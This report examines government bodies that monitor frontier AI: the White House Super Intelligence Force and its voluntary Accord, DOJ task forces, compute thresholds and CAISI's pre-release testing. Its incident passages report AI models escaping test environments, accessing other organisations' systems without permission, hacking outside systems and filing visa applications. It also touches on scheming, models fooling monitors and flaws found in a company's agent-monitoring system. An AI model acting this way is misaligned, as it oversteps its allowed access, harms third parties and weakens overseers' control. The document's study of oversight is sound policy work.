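# Government task forces that monitor AI progress and what their mandates cover

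## What a government can watch, and at which stage

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build them, and most of what happens to a model before its release is out of public view. Since 2023, governments have set up task forces, institutes and offices to track what these models can do and what risks they carry. The White House has a Super Intelligence Force, Britain has an AI Security Institute, the European Commission has an AI Office, and several Asian countries have institutes of their own.

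A monitoring body's mandate is what a government has formally told it to do, along with its powers to do it. To understand a mandate, it helps to know when the body can examine a model and what it can do if a company refuses. Access ranges from early in a model's life to shortly before release, and some bodies can fine a company while others depend on its goodwill.

### The life of a frontier model

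A model goes through four stages: planning and training, testing and internal use, release, and use after release. The first two count as development and the last two as deployment.

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Before training, the company decides how many parameters to use, gathers data, cuts the data into tokens (short pieces of text, often part of a word) and reserves chips. The training run then takes weeks or months. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and software adjusts the parameters after each error. A government could learn from the plan alone how large the model will be, when the run will start, and how the company means to protect the result from theft. During the run, it could test checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model, and detect a dangerous ability long before any customer does.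 In guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) encourages "close informal cooperation" with developers at this stage.

After the main training run comes post-training, in which engineers refine the model on chosen examples and reward it for good answers. The company also tests the model and uses it internally. An outsider could learn more at this stage than at any other. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions for companies about capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They include which tasks the model does and whether it runs for minutes, hours or days without a person steering it. Others cover what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, whether anyone has tried to make the model fool its monitors, and how many employees have access.

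At release, the company sells access to the model or publishes its parameters, usually with a document describing how it tested the model. Some governments test the model shortly before release. This testing falls at the very end of development, when the model is finished or nearly finished and the company has often set a launch date.

Once a model is on the market, a government can learn a lot about it from the news, without special powers or the company's help. Users complain, academics test the model, competitors analyze it and journalists write about it. But the government learns about any harm only after it has begun.

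### Why internal use is different from release

Internal use means a company's own use of a model it has not released, for example to write code or do research. A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Anthropic has said that its employees widely used its Mythos model late in its development. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic also reported an average fourfold productivity gain among its staff from an early version.

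The model a company uses internally may also behave differently from the one it later sells. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may also read the company's private code, change experimental code and launch new training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do on the company's servers. A government that tests only the release version may therefore be testing a model with more safeguards and fewer permissions than the one the company already uses.

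Internal use of AI doesn't produce the complaints and news stories that follow a release, so officials know only what the company chooses to tell them. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which oversight needs information that only oversight could compel companies to disclose. The US government gets more information from other dangerous industries. Nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial protocols before they test on people. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal use, acknowledges throughout how little outsiders know about the way companies organise it.

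Companies have reasons for secrecy. A competitor might learn from a report on internal use that a large training run is under way, or an attacker might learn how the safeguards work. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only summaries and giving regulators the details in confidence. That seems adequate for trade secrets but, as they concede, it does nothing for a company whose real worry is that the regulator will dislike what it reads.

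### What a body can do about it

The weakest power a government body can have is to ask companies for access. A body with only this power relies on voluntary agreements, which a company can decline or leave without legal penalty. The company also decides what to show and when, but these agreements can still yield a good deal. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their safety filters, and the testers found ways around them that the companies then closed.

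A government with the power to require reports can make companies answer. California, for example, requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. But the company still writes the report, and an official who receives only a summary cannot independently check it.

Inspection and testing allow that check. An example that involved no government shows the value of looking directly. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic did not know about and so could not have reported.

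The strongest power is to halt a training run, forbid a release, or take a model out of use. Few governments have it in any form. The European Commission lists requests for information, evaluations of models, and measures up to recalling a model from the market among the AI Act's enforcement powers. Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, have backed these powers since August 2026, so a request for information carries much more force than one made under a voluntary agreement. A model can be recalled, however, only once it is on the market. In the United States, a shutdown power is still a proposal. A bipartisan bill of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems that it deems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

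A body can hold strong powers at one stage and none at another. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill from September 2025, would let officials demand a developer's code, data and model parameters. But Kwon and Casper found that its enforcement applies only once a company releases a system externally.

Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, has it write code and run experiments until September, and then sells it. Under the bill, officials would have nothing to enforce until September, when they would gain a great deal of power. If the company never sold the model, they would never have anything to enforce. They would also need to know already which company to investigate, which they couldn't learn from a model used only internally. This is awkward because the bill orders evaluations of "scheming behavior" (a model covertly working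 against its overseers) and loss of control, and a model with wide permissions inside its developer is an obvious place for both to occur.

### Counting computation

A law that applies before release must identify the models it covers before anyone knows what they can do. Most such laws use a training-compute threshold, which is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in training above which legal duties begin. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. More training computation has fairly predictably produced a better model, and computation is easier to measure than ability. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that large-scale computing is detectable, that a supplier can withhold it, and that few firms make the chips.

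A simple formula gives the estimate:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For every token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to correct each parameter takes about 4 more. (In models that switch on only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.)

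Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act but below the 10^26 threshold in California's law, so the model would trigger duties in the EU but not in California. To reach 10^26 on the same data, it would need about 1.1 trillion parameters.

The formula also reproduces the European Commission's figure of 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Another method multiplies the hours the chips ran by their speed and by the share of that speed the run used. The Commission applies this method to 370,000 hours on one type of Nvidia chip and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

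A company chooses the parameters and tokens in advance, so it can calculate the total training compute before training starts. The practical advantage of a compute threshold is that a duty can begin at the planning stage, before the model has any abilities to test. The weakness is that the government usually relies on the company's own figure, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes of the regimes it examines. The thresholds also stay fixed while training compute grows. The same paper says that training compute for frontier systems doubles about every six months. At that pace, the largest runs go from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about 20 months, and a threshold meant to catch a few exceptional models soon catches many ordinary ones.

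A more serious problem is that the count leaves out inference, the computation used to run a finished model. A model often gives a better answer when it uses more inference on a problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained below a threshold could use extra inference to match models trained above it. The main limit in early 2025 was that many techniques stopped helping beyond a certain amount of inference, and raising that amount took skilled research.

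The 400-billion-parameter model above uses about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so after processing 45 trillion tokens it has used as much computation in running as it did in training. A company with many copies working on its own research could use that much without moving the model any closer to a threshold. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing threshold regime attaches its duties to training computation, not inference.

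Developers can stay under the threshold in other ways. *Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who name fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding an already trained model. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's output, also passes on ability with a fraction of the original computation. Reinforcement learning after the main run can raise performance a lot with little computation, so the total may barely change even if a law counts post-training.

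Some authors would adjust the thresholds instead of dropping them. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping 10^26 FLOP for models in general and adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy use of inference. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four of them set compute thresholds, and only one sets a numerical limit on post-training, at 10^23 FLOP. Officials can use a threshold reasonably well to decide which developers to look at first, but it is a poor measure of what a model can do, so someone still has to test the model.

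### Task forces that monitor no models

A body's name is a poor guide to what it monitors. The US Justice Department has had an AI Litigation Task Force since 9 January 2026. In the founding memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the Attorney General gave it the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with the federal policy of light regulation. Its members come from the department's legal offices, and the memo gives them no role in testing models or collecting reports on them.

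In April 2026, for example, the Department of Justice went to court against a state reporting duty by joining a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI. The suit challenges a Colorado law that imposes disclosure, reporting and prevention duties on those who develop or use algorithms for decisions such as mortgage lending and hiring. It is unclear whether this was formally the task force's work. *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department did not answer that question when Axios asked.

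In November 2026 the department announced a larger unit, the Super Intelligence Task Force, which is to absorb the litigation group. *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the name follows President Trump's order that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence" in official documents. The unit leads prosecutions of people, firms and foreign states that use AI for crimes such as fraud. It also coordinates civil enforcement, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

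On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026), in coordination with the new unit, issued guidance on how prosecutors will judge companies' compliance programmes. Companies should be ready to explain what their AI has permission to do and how managers learn of incidents. A prosecutor might therefore learn a good deal about how a company uses a model internally, but during an investigation, after something has gone wrong. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the guidance creates no new legal obligations and that the department disclaims any role as a "general regulator" of how companies build or use AI.

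The Justice Department's unit is also easy to confuse with the White House Super Intelligence Force. The unit is the department's main point of contact for the Force, but they are separate bodies, and the Force is the one responsible for following AI progress.

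## The White House Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on 4 October 2026. He wrote that it would coordinate federal work so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and that it would protect the interests of all Americans, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). That description puts staying ahead first, and only the aim of protecting Americans' interests leaves room for tracking what the models can do and what could go wrong with them.

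The Force has very little formal power. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has no statutory authority, no budget and no place in government, and that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It can ask companies to cooperate, but without a statute it cannot demand a model, fine a company or stop a training run. Still, the people asking include the vice president and the heads of several powerful agencies, so a company that wants government contracts or a friendly hearing on regulation has good reason to answer them.

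### From the Accord to the charter

The Force followed a summer of incidents in which AI models got out of their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from an evaluation and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. In September Trump talked of watching the industry closely "through the Department of Justice". Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, quotes that remark in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* and notes that the tone had softened considerably two weeks later.

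On 29 September Trump signed two easily confused documents. One was the executive order on calling AI "super intelligence", published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Trump also asked Congress to write the term into law. The order came before the Force, but it concerns wording and gives nobody power over an AI company.

The other document was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with one page of text and one page of signatures. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign. No European company signed, and according to Stan the White House had not asked any to.

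Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The vice president used the occasion to praise the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

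Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, described the Force to *The Wall Street Journal* on 3 October, the day before Trump's post. It would have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to determine the federal government's responsibilities (Political Wire, *New AI Czar Unveils Goals*, 2026). Clayton also said in the interview that the Force would prevent overregulation that stifles innovation (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026), which partly answered the question of the government's role before the Force first met.

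The Force adopted a charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which began the 120-day period that ends on about 12 February 2027. The White House gave its announcement first to the news site Semafor, which reported it in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The charter does not appear to be public. The Force is an advisory group with no statute behind it, so the charter is the nearest thing it has to a legal mandate. Outsiders can't check whether the charter requires the Force to track models during training, whether it mentions internal use, or what happens to the Force after day 120.

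At the same meeting the Force agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. Gold lists three areas for it to evaluate:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those with both civilian and military or harmful uses
- "model control and accountability"

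The last area, model control, is the closest to monitoring. A report on it could hardly avoid the summer's incidents, all of which happened during testing. But the council's role is advisory, and its report will be only as well informed as the companies allow, unless another part of the government gets access to them. New laws and rules did not come up at the meeting, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

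### The leaders and their tasks

Clayton chairs the Force and is in effect the administration's AI czar. He and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run its working group on the Accord. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, and much of the Force's thinking about audits and boards resembles how that market works.

The three vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson. Michael, the Pentagon's research and technology chief, is to build a system for companies to report problems to the government, which is the most important task for monitoring. Stan describes the system's purpose as early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and other issues.

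Kupor is a Silicon Valley veteran who directs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources department. According to Curi (2026) in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, his first task is to collect views from the energy, manufacturing, security and financial services industries. Kupor told Curi that the Force might recommend that different federal agencies each regulate a part of AI, though he thought it was too early to know.

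Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices and can compel companies to hand over documents, so he has the most obvious legal authority over AI companies of any vice chair. He had already opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. In early October, Stan expected formal demands within weeks.

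The Force wants companies to volunteer bad news, but one of its leaders is investigating two of those companies over the same kind of news. A company's lawyers would probably ask whether a report sent to Michael could end up in Ferguson's case file. The United States dealt with a similar problem in aviation decades ago by having NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, collect pilots' confidential reports of their own mistakes. Michael's system may need similar protection if companies are to report anything embarrassing.

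The wider membership includes the vice president, the defense secretary, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the previous AI czar, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Curi reports that Bessent and Wiles have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, while Sacks and Michael worry that new rules would slow development or protect the leading companies from competition. Michael, who is building the reporting system, is therefore among the members most wary of regulation, and he may build a light system. Companies may also tell him things they wouldn't tell someone who wanted to regulate them.

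### The Accord's four layers

The Accord is the Force's main tool. Mascellino describes four layers of controls and audits that companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up.

The first layer is internal controls. The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. It looks particularly for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. It should also make sure its models do not hack or otherwise access technical systems in ways nobody intended.

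The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and whether the company has fixed the problems it found. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work. The fourth is an independent committee of the board. It receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and must ensure that the company fixes what they find.

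Banks and listed companies organise their financial controls in much the same way. One group does the work, another checks it, an outside firm audits it, and a board committee hears from all of them. This is meant to make it hard for any executive to hide a problem, because several people outside that executive's control will have seen it.

Suppose a company is halfway through a training run and a checkpoint is far better at breaking into computer networks than anyone had predicted. Under the first layer, staff should notice. The internal team then checks that the detection worked and that someone acted on it, for example by tightening security around the model. Some months later, the external auditor examines whether those controls were adequate and reports to the board committee. If everyone does their job, at least four groups now know about the model, but none of them works for the government,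 and the four layers don't require any of them to inform it.

The main weakness of the Accord as a monitoring arrangement is that the companies do the monitoring. Its first layer covers training, so it starts earlier than many laws do. But as Mascellino describes the layers, all reports go no further than the board, and the government gets no access to models, no copy of the auditor's report and no veto over a training run or a release.

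The government has other ways to learn about unreleased models. The Commerce Department runs voluntary reviews and, according to Curi, has already reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Michael's reporting system should eventually provide information about incidents. The working group under Clayton and Cairncross can also ask a company about progress on its controls. A company can refuse any of these requests without breaking the Accord.

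It is also unclear whether the first layer covers internal use, which can continue long after training ends and before any release. Some researchers call this "internal deployment", which would bring it under the first layer, but a company that takes "deployment" to mean release to customers could conclude that it isn't covered. Since the summer's incidents began in test environments, a sentence settling the matter would have been worth adding, and the document had room for it.

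### The visa applications

The Force got its first case in the week of its first meeting, when it learned that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. Stan reports that the four leaders responded with a message telling all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

Filling in a visa form arguably falls under the Accord's clause about models accessing technical systems in unintended ways, even though it is not hacking. It also happened during development, out of public view. The Force therefore needs to hear about cases like this, and the leaders were right to care how quickly companies report them.

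It is less clear what authority the Force had to demand this. No statute gave it that authority, and neither did the Accord, whose four layers send reports to the company's own board and include no duty to notify the government, let alone a deadline. The charter can organise the Force's work but cannot bind a company that never agreed to it.

The force's remaining leverage comes from its leaders' other jobs. Ferguson's FTC could investigate a company that had misled the public about its safety practices. The Pentagon, where Michael works, is a very large customer. Trump himself can praise or attack a company to an audience of millions. None of this amounts to a legal duty to report, but a company would be unwise to ignore it. The warning probably works best on companies that depend on the government's goodwill, and less well on one that has fallen out with the administration and has little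 left to lose.

A demand without a rule behind it is also vague. For example, engineers might find strange entries in a log on a Monday and establish on Thursday that a test model caused them, and the company might tell the government the following Tuesday. That is eight days after the first sign of trouble, but five days after anyone knew what had happened. An official could call the report delayed and the company could disagree, and neither could cite a rule to support its position.

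Michael's system could settle this if it specifies when the reporting period begins, how serious an incident has to be, and who receives the report. Nguyen wants the Force and the industry to write such notification procedures together for major national security and cybersecurity incidents. His example is the OpenAI incidents that compromised the AI company Hugging Face and other institutions. Even good procedures would depend on the company's willingness to follow them and would cover only the incidents it noticed.

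### The December deadlines

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies met the Force and agreed on a timetable. Clayton, all three vice chairs, and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, attended. The White House published the commitments that evening, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The table matches each commitment to the layer it seems to belong to.

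| Layer of the Accord | Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checking team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire an auditor | 31 December 2026 |
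| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

This is progress because a company without an external auditor on 1 January will have visibly missed a deadline it agreed to, which was impossible under the Accord alone. It also shows that a body without legal powers can get a commitment from six large companies in under two months.

The commitments remain voluntary, and most of them are about setting things up. A company commits to hiring an auditor by the end of December, but there is no deadline for finishing the audit. It also commits to announcing a timeline for its technical controls, whose dates it sets itself. The board committee's meeting is only a goal.

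It is also odd that the auditors arrive by 31 December, a month before the minimum standards for the controls they are supposed to assess are due. These are "internal" standards, which suggests that each company writes its own. One company might promise to test every checkpoint for dangerous abilities, and another to test only the finished model. Both could then pass an audit, and an outsider would learn little from the results about which company was safer. Financial auditors can compare companies because all companies follow the same accounting rules, which are set by outside bodies.

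The commitments also don't define "auditor". It could be an accounting firm that checks whether the company followed its written procedures, or a technical evaluator like METR that tries to break the controls. An audit of procedures might well have missed the vulnerabilities that METR's staff member found in Anthropic's monitoring system, because a company can follow its procedures and still have a flaw that nobody there knows about. It also matters who pays the auditor and how much access the auditor gets, including whether it can examine models the company has not released. The company chooses the auditor and can presumably replace one it finds too strict.

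The Force's 120 days end 12 days after the last deadline. By then it should know whether the companies have hired their auditors and formed their teams, but few audits are likely to be finished, and the Force has no right to read them. So it will have to decide whether self-policing is enough before there is much evidence on whether it works.

### The case for company self-policing

Kupor has made the fullest public case for the administration's approach. He told Curi that the worst mistake would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and use it to write rules with unintended consequences. AI changes faster than Congress legislates, so a detailed law could be out of date by the time it takes effect.

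He has a point, since the fixed training-compute thresholds in existing laws have already become outdated. A law listing the exact tests every model must pass would probably become outdated even faster.

Kupor's objection is much weaker against rules that don't depend on the current state of the technology. A duty to tell the government within a set number of days when a test model gets into someone else's computers would make as much sense in five years as it does now, and so would a right to see the external auditor's report. The objection is a good reason to avoid writing technical standards into law, but it doesn't explain why the government should have no legal right to information. The Accord concedes that turning its measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

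Kupor also argues that the law already provides a backstop. According to Curi, he and other officials believe that outside audits and direct reports to the board have severe consequences under securities law, comparable to those of traditional government oversight.

American securities law generally forbids companies from misleading investors about anything important to them. If an external auditor tells the board committee in March that the controls on a new model do not work, and the company assures investors in April that they do, shareholders can sue and the SEC can bring a case. The auditor's report is evidence that the directors knew, whereas without an audit they could have pleaded ignorance. The third and fourth layers therefore add legal pressure, and directors tend to take personal embarrassment in court seriously.

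Securities law protects investors from being misled, but it does not protect anyone from a dangerous model. A company can often comply by disclosing a risk properly, and securities law then lets it go on taking that risk. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reports. A general warning like this would not excuse the company if it hid a specific failure. But a small incident, such as a test model filing visa applications, may be too minor to matter to the share price of a very large company, even if it is a worrying sign about the model.

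Securities law also requires some companies to disclose more than others. Google, Meta and Nvidia are listed, so they have to publish regular reports. OpenAI has put off its listing, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". The ban on fraud covers private share sales too, but private companies publish far less for anyone to check. Lawsuits also come after the damage, often by years. They can punish a company that ignored a warning, but they do little to help an official find out what is happening inside it now.

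Critics can also point to recent history. According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the Accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. People inside OpenAI saw the problem coming, but their warnings were not enough to prevent it. A defender of the Accord could fairly reply that the fourth layer addresses this by sending warnings to a board committee as well as the executives. The board might do better, but it would still be a handful of directors weighing a delay against the company's commercial interests, and nobody outside the company could see what they decided or why.

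The signatories disagree about how much they have settled. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the same page and called it only "a start".

### An industry body to set the standards

The Accord encourages the companies to meet regularly and agree on standards and best practices. Nguyen considers this an overlooked concession by Trump and expects it to lead to a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry body that writes rules for its own members, usually overseen by a government agency. He predicts that Clayton will implicitly allow the six companies to create one. The Force would offer voluntary guidance, check whether the SRO was hurting the United States in its competition with China, and consider whether an executive order or a law should support it.

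The model for a self-regulatory organization (SRO) is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. Clayton oversaw FINRA as chair of the SEC. An SRO would fix one of the problems with the December deadlines, because all six companies would work to the same standards and auditors could compare the companies. Engineers from the companies would also understand the technology better than most officials and could revise a standard in weeks, which would address Kupor's worry about static rules.

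Nguyen supports the idea but doubts that anyone would trust the six companies if they alone decided what safety means, what to measure and who judges the result. He expects that, left to themselves, they would measure whether AI can develop itself automatically, how capable it is in cyber, biological and chemical matters, and how controllable and aligned it is. These are serious risks that a government monitoring body would want to know about, but Nguyen objects that the list omits other people's concerns. Intelligence officials would ask whether a model can produce classified insights, and civil society groups would ask whether it leaks sensitive personal information. If the standard leaves these questions out, a model could meet it and still be unacceptable to them.

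He would fix this by involving those people from the start. A federally funded laboratory with experience in testing frontier AI, such as Sandia National Laboratories, would represent the national security community in helping decide what to measure. Civil society groups would nominate an organisation to present the harms they consider worst, such as threats to children and privacy violations by AI agents.

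Nguyen would also widen the membership. He argues that FINRA earned its legitimacy by having thousands of members and an independent board that includes public representatives. This makes it hard for a few firms to capture, a protection that a group of six lacks. He proposes a second category of members that would include government laboratories, public-interest groups, and banks and health-care companies that use frontier models. If the SRO rejected their advice, these members could say so publicly or take the matter to a government overseer chosen by the Force. Allies would also have a forum, and he mentions Britain's AI Security Institute as one participant.

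These changes would improve the standards, but they don't give the SRO the powers that make FINRA effective. The law requires brokerages that deal with the public to join FINRA. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, and FINRA can fine its members or expel them, which generally puts them out of business. An AI company expelled from a voluntary SRO could keep training models. Microsoft and Amazon have already declined to sign, with no obvious penalty. Six rivals who jointly decide what everyone may build could also face challenges under competition law, which Ferguson's agency enforces, and smaller developers might reasonably suspect that the standards were meant to keep them out.

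An SRO would bring the government closer to AI development only if companies had to share what they learned with an official. Nguyen's overseer could fill that role. But the post would need to be based permanently in an agency, because the Force has work planned only until February. It would also need a statute giving its holder access to information that companies don't want to share.

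## US federal testing of models before release

Two permanent agencies, the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), lead federal testing of AI models. The Super Intelligence Force does not test models itself. Commerce has tested frontier models under voluntary agreements since 2024. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, took a leading role in June 2026, when President Trump ordered a new programme of pre-release testing.

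### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department's testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, which President Biden established by executive order, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The order also required companies to report large training runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the institute remained, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI that June. Carvao (2025) saw the emphasis move from safety to "secure innovation". He found Lutnick's statement somewhat contradictory because Lutnick promised to uphold national security standards without letting them limit innovators.

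CAISI's legal basis is weak. NIST credits Commerce Secretary Lutnick with re-establishing it, so a successor could presumably reverse that decision. No statute lets the government force a company to hand over a model.

CAISI is also small compared with the companies it tests. An unofficial wiki page, *US AI Safety Institute*, puts its initial budget at $10 million in March 2024. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*, also unofficial, lists six technical teams in April 2026 and 17 tasks under Trump's AI Action Plan. Axios reports that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was CAISI's director for four days before the administration reportedly pushed him out. Chris Fall replaced him.

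The centre's name changed again after Trump's September order on the term "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its current remit. CAISSI is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It should focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. SSTI described CAISI's 2025 remit in nearly the same words, so the second renaming seems to have changed little besides the name.

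The centre's remit also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so it represents the industry abroad while testing its products at home. Officials may be slow to criticise a model they have defended to foreign governments, although this doesn't make the tests dishonest.

### What the agreements let CAISI test

The first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Microsoft agreed to government testing several months before it declined to sign the Accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord but were not among the five companies with testing agreements in May.

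NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that the five agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterward, and do joint research with the developers. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. NIST doesn't break that total down, and an evaluation could range from a quick check of one ability to weeks of work, so the total is weak evidence of how closely CAISI has examined any single model.

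Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. An ordinary model will often refuse to help with an attack, and testers then cannot determine whether it could have helped. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can ask questions based on secret knowledge, for example about weapons.

A model "before it is public" could in principle be a checkpoint or a model that the company has used internally for months, but the company decides when to offer it for testing. NIST does not describe any right for CAISI to see a training run or to learn what a model does inside the company.

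CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). The institute set it up in November 2024 to bring experts from other parts of the government into its testing. A small centre of AI specialists probably lacks enough experts on pathogens, nuclear material or military networks, and the agencies that employ those experts probably don't know how to test a language model. According to NIST, evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's evaluations and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. TRAINS was therefore still working in May 2026. Its role since then is less certain, because Trump's June order gave cyber testing to a different group of agencies and did not mention TRAINS.

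### One evaluation in detail

In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), on rented chips with the developer's recommended settings. To check its setup, CAISI first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results. It then tested the model on nine benchmarks, covering five domains, that it had chosen before seeing any results.

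Two of the nine benchmarks were not public, so the model was unlikely to have seen their questions in training. One of these two was PortBench, CAISI's own test of whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. The table shows the scores on five of the nine benchmarks, with two American models for comparison.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
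|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

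p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time, and its chance of success rises the more its ability exceeds the difficulty. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then put the abilities on a scale where every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

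CAISI then plotted ability against release date for 35 models and found that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about eight months. DeepSeek had reported that V4 matched models that were only two months old. CAISI's choice of tests explains much of the difference. DeepSeek V4 did about as well as Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but much worse on hacking, abstract reasoning and PortBench. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the estimated lag would change if they were weighted differently.

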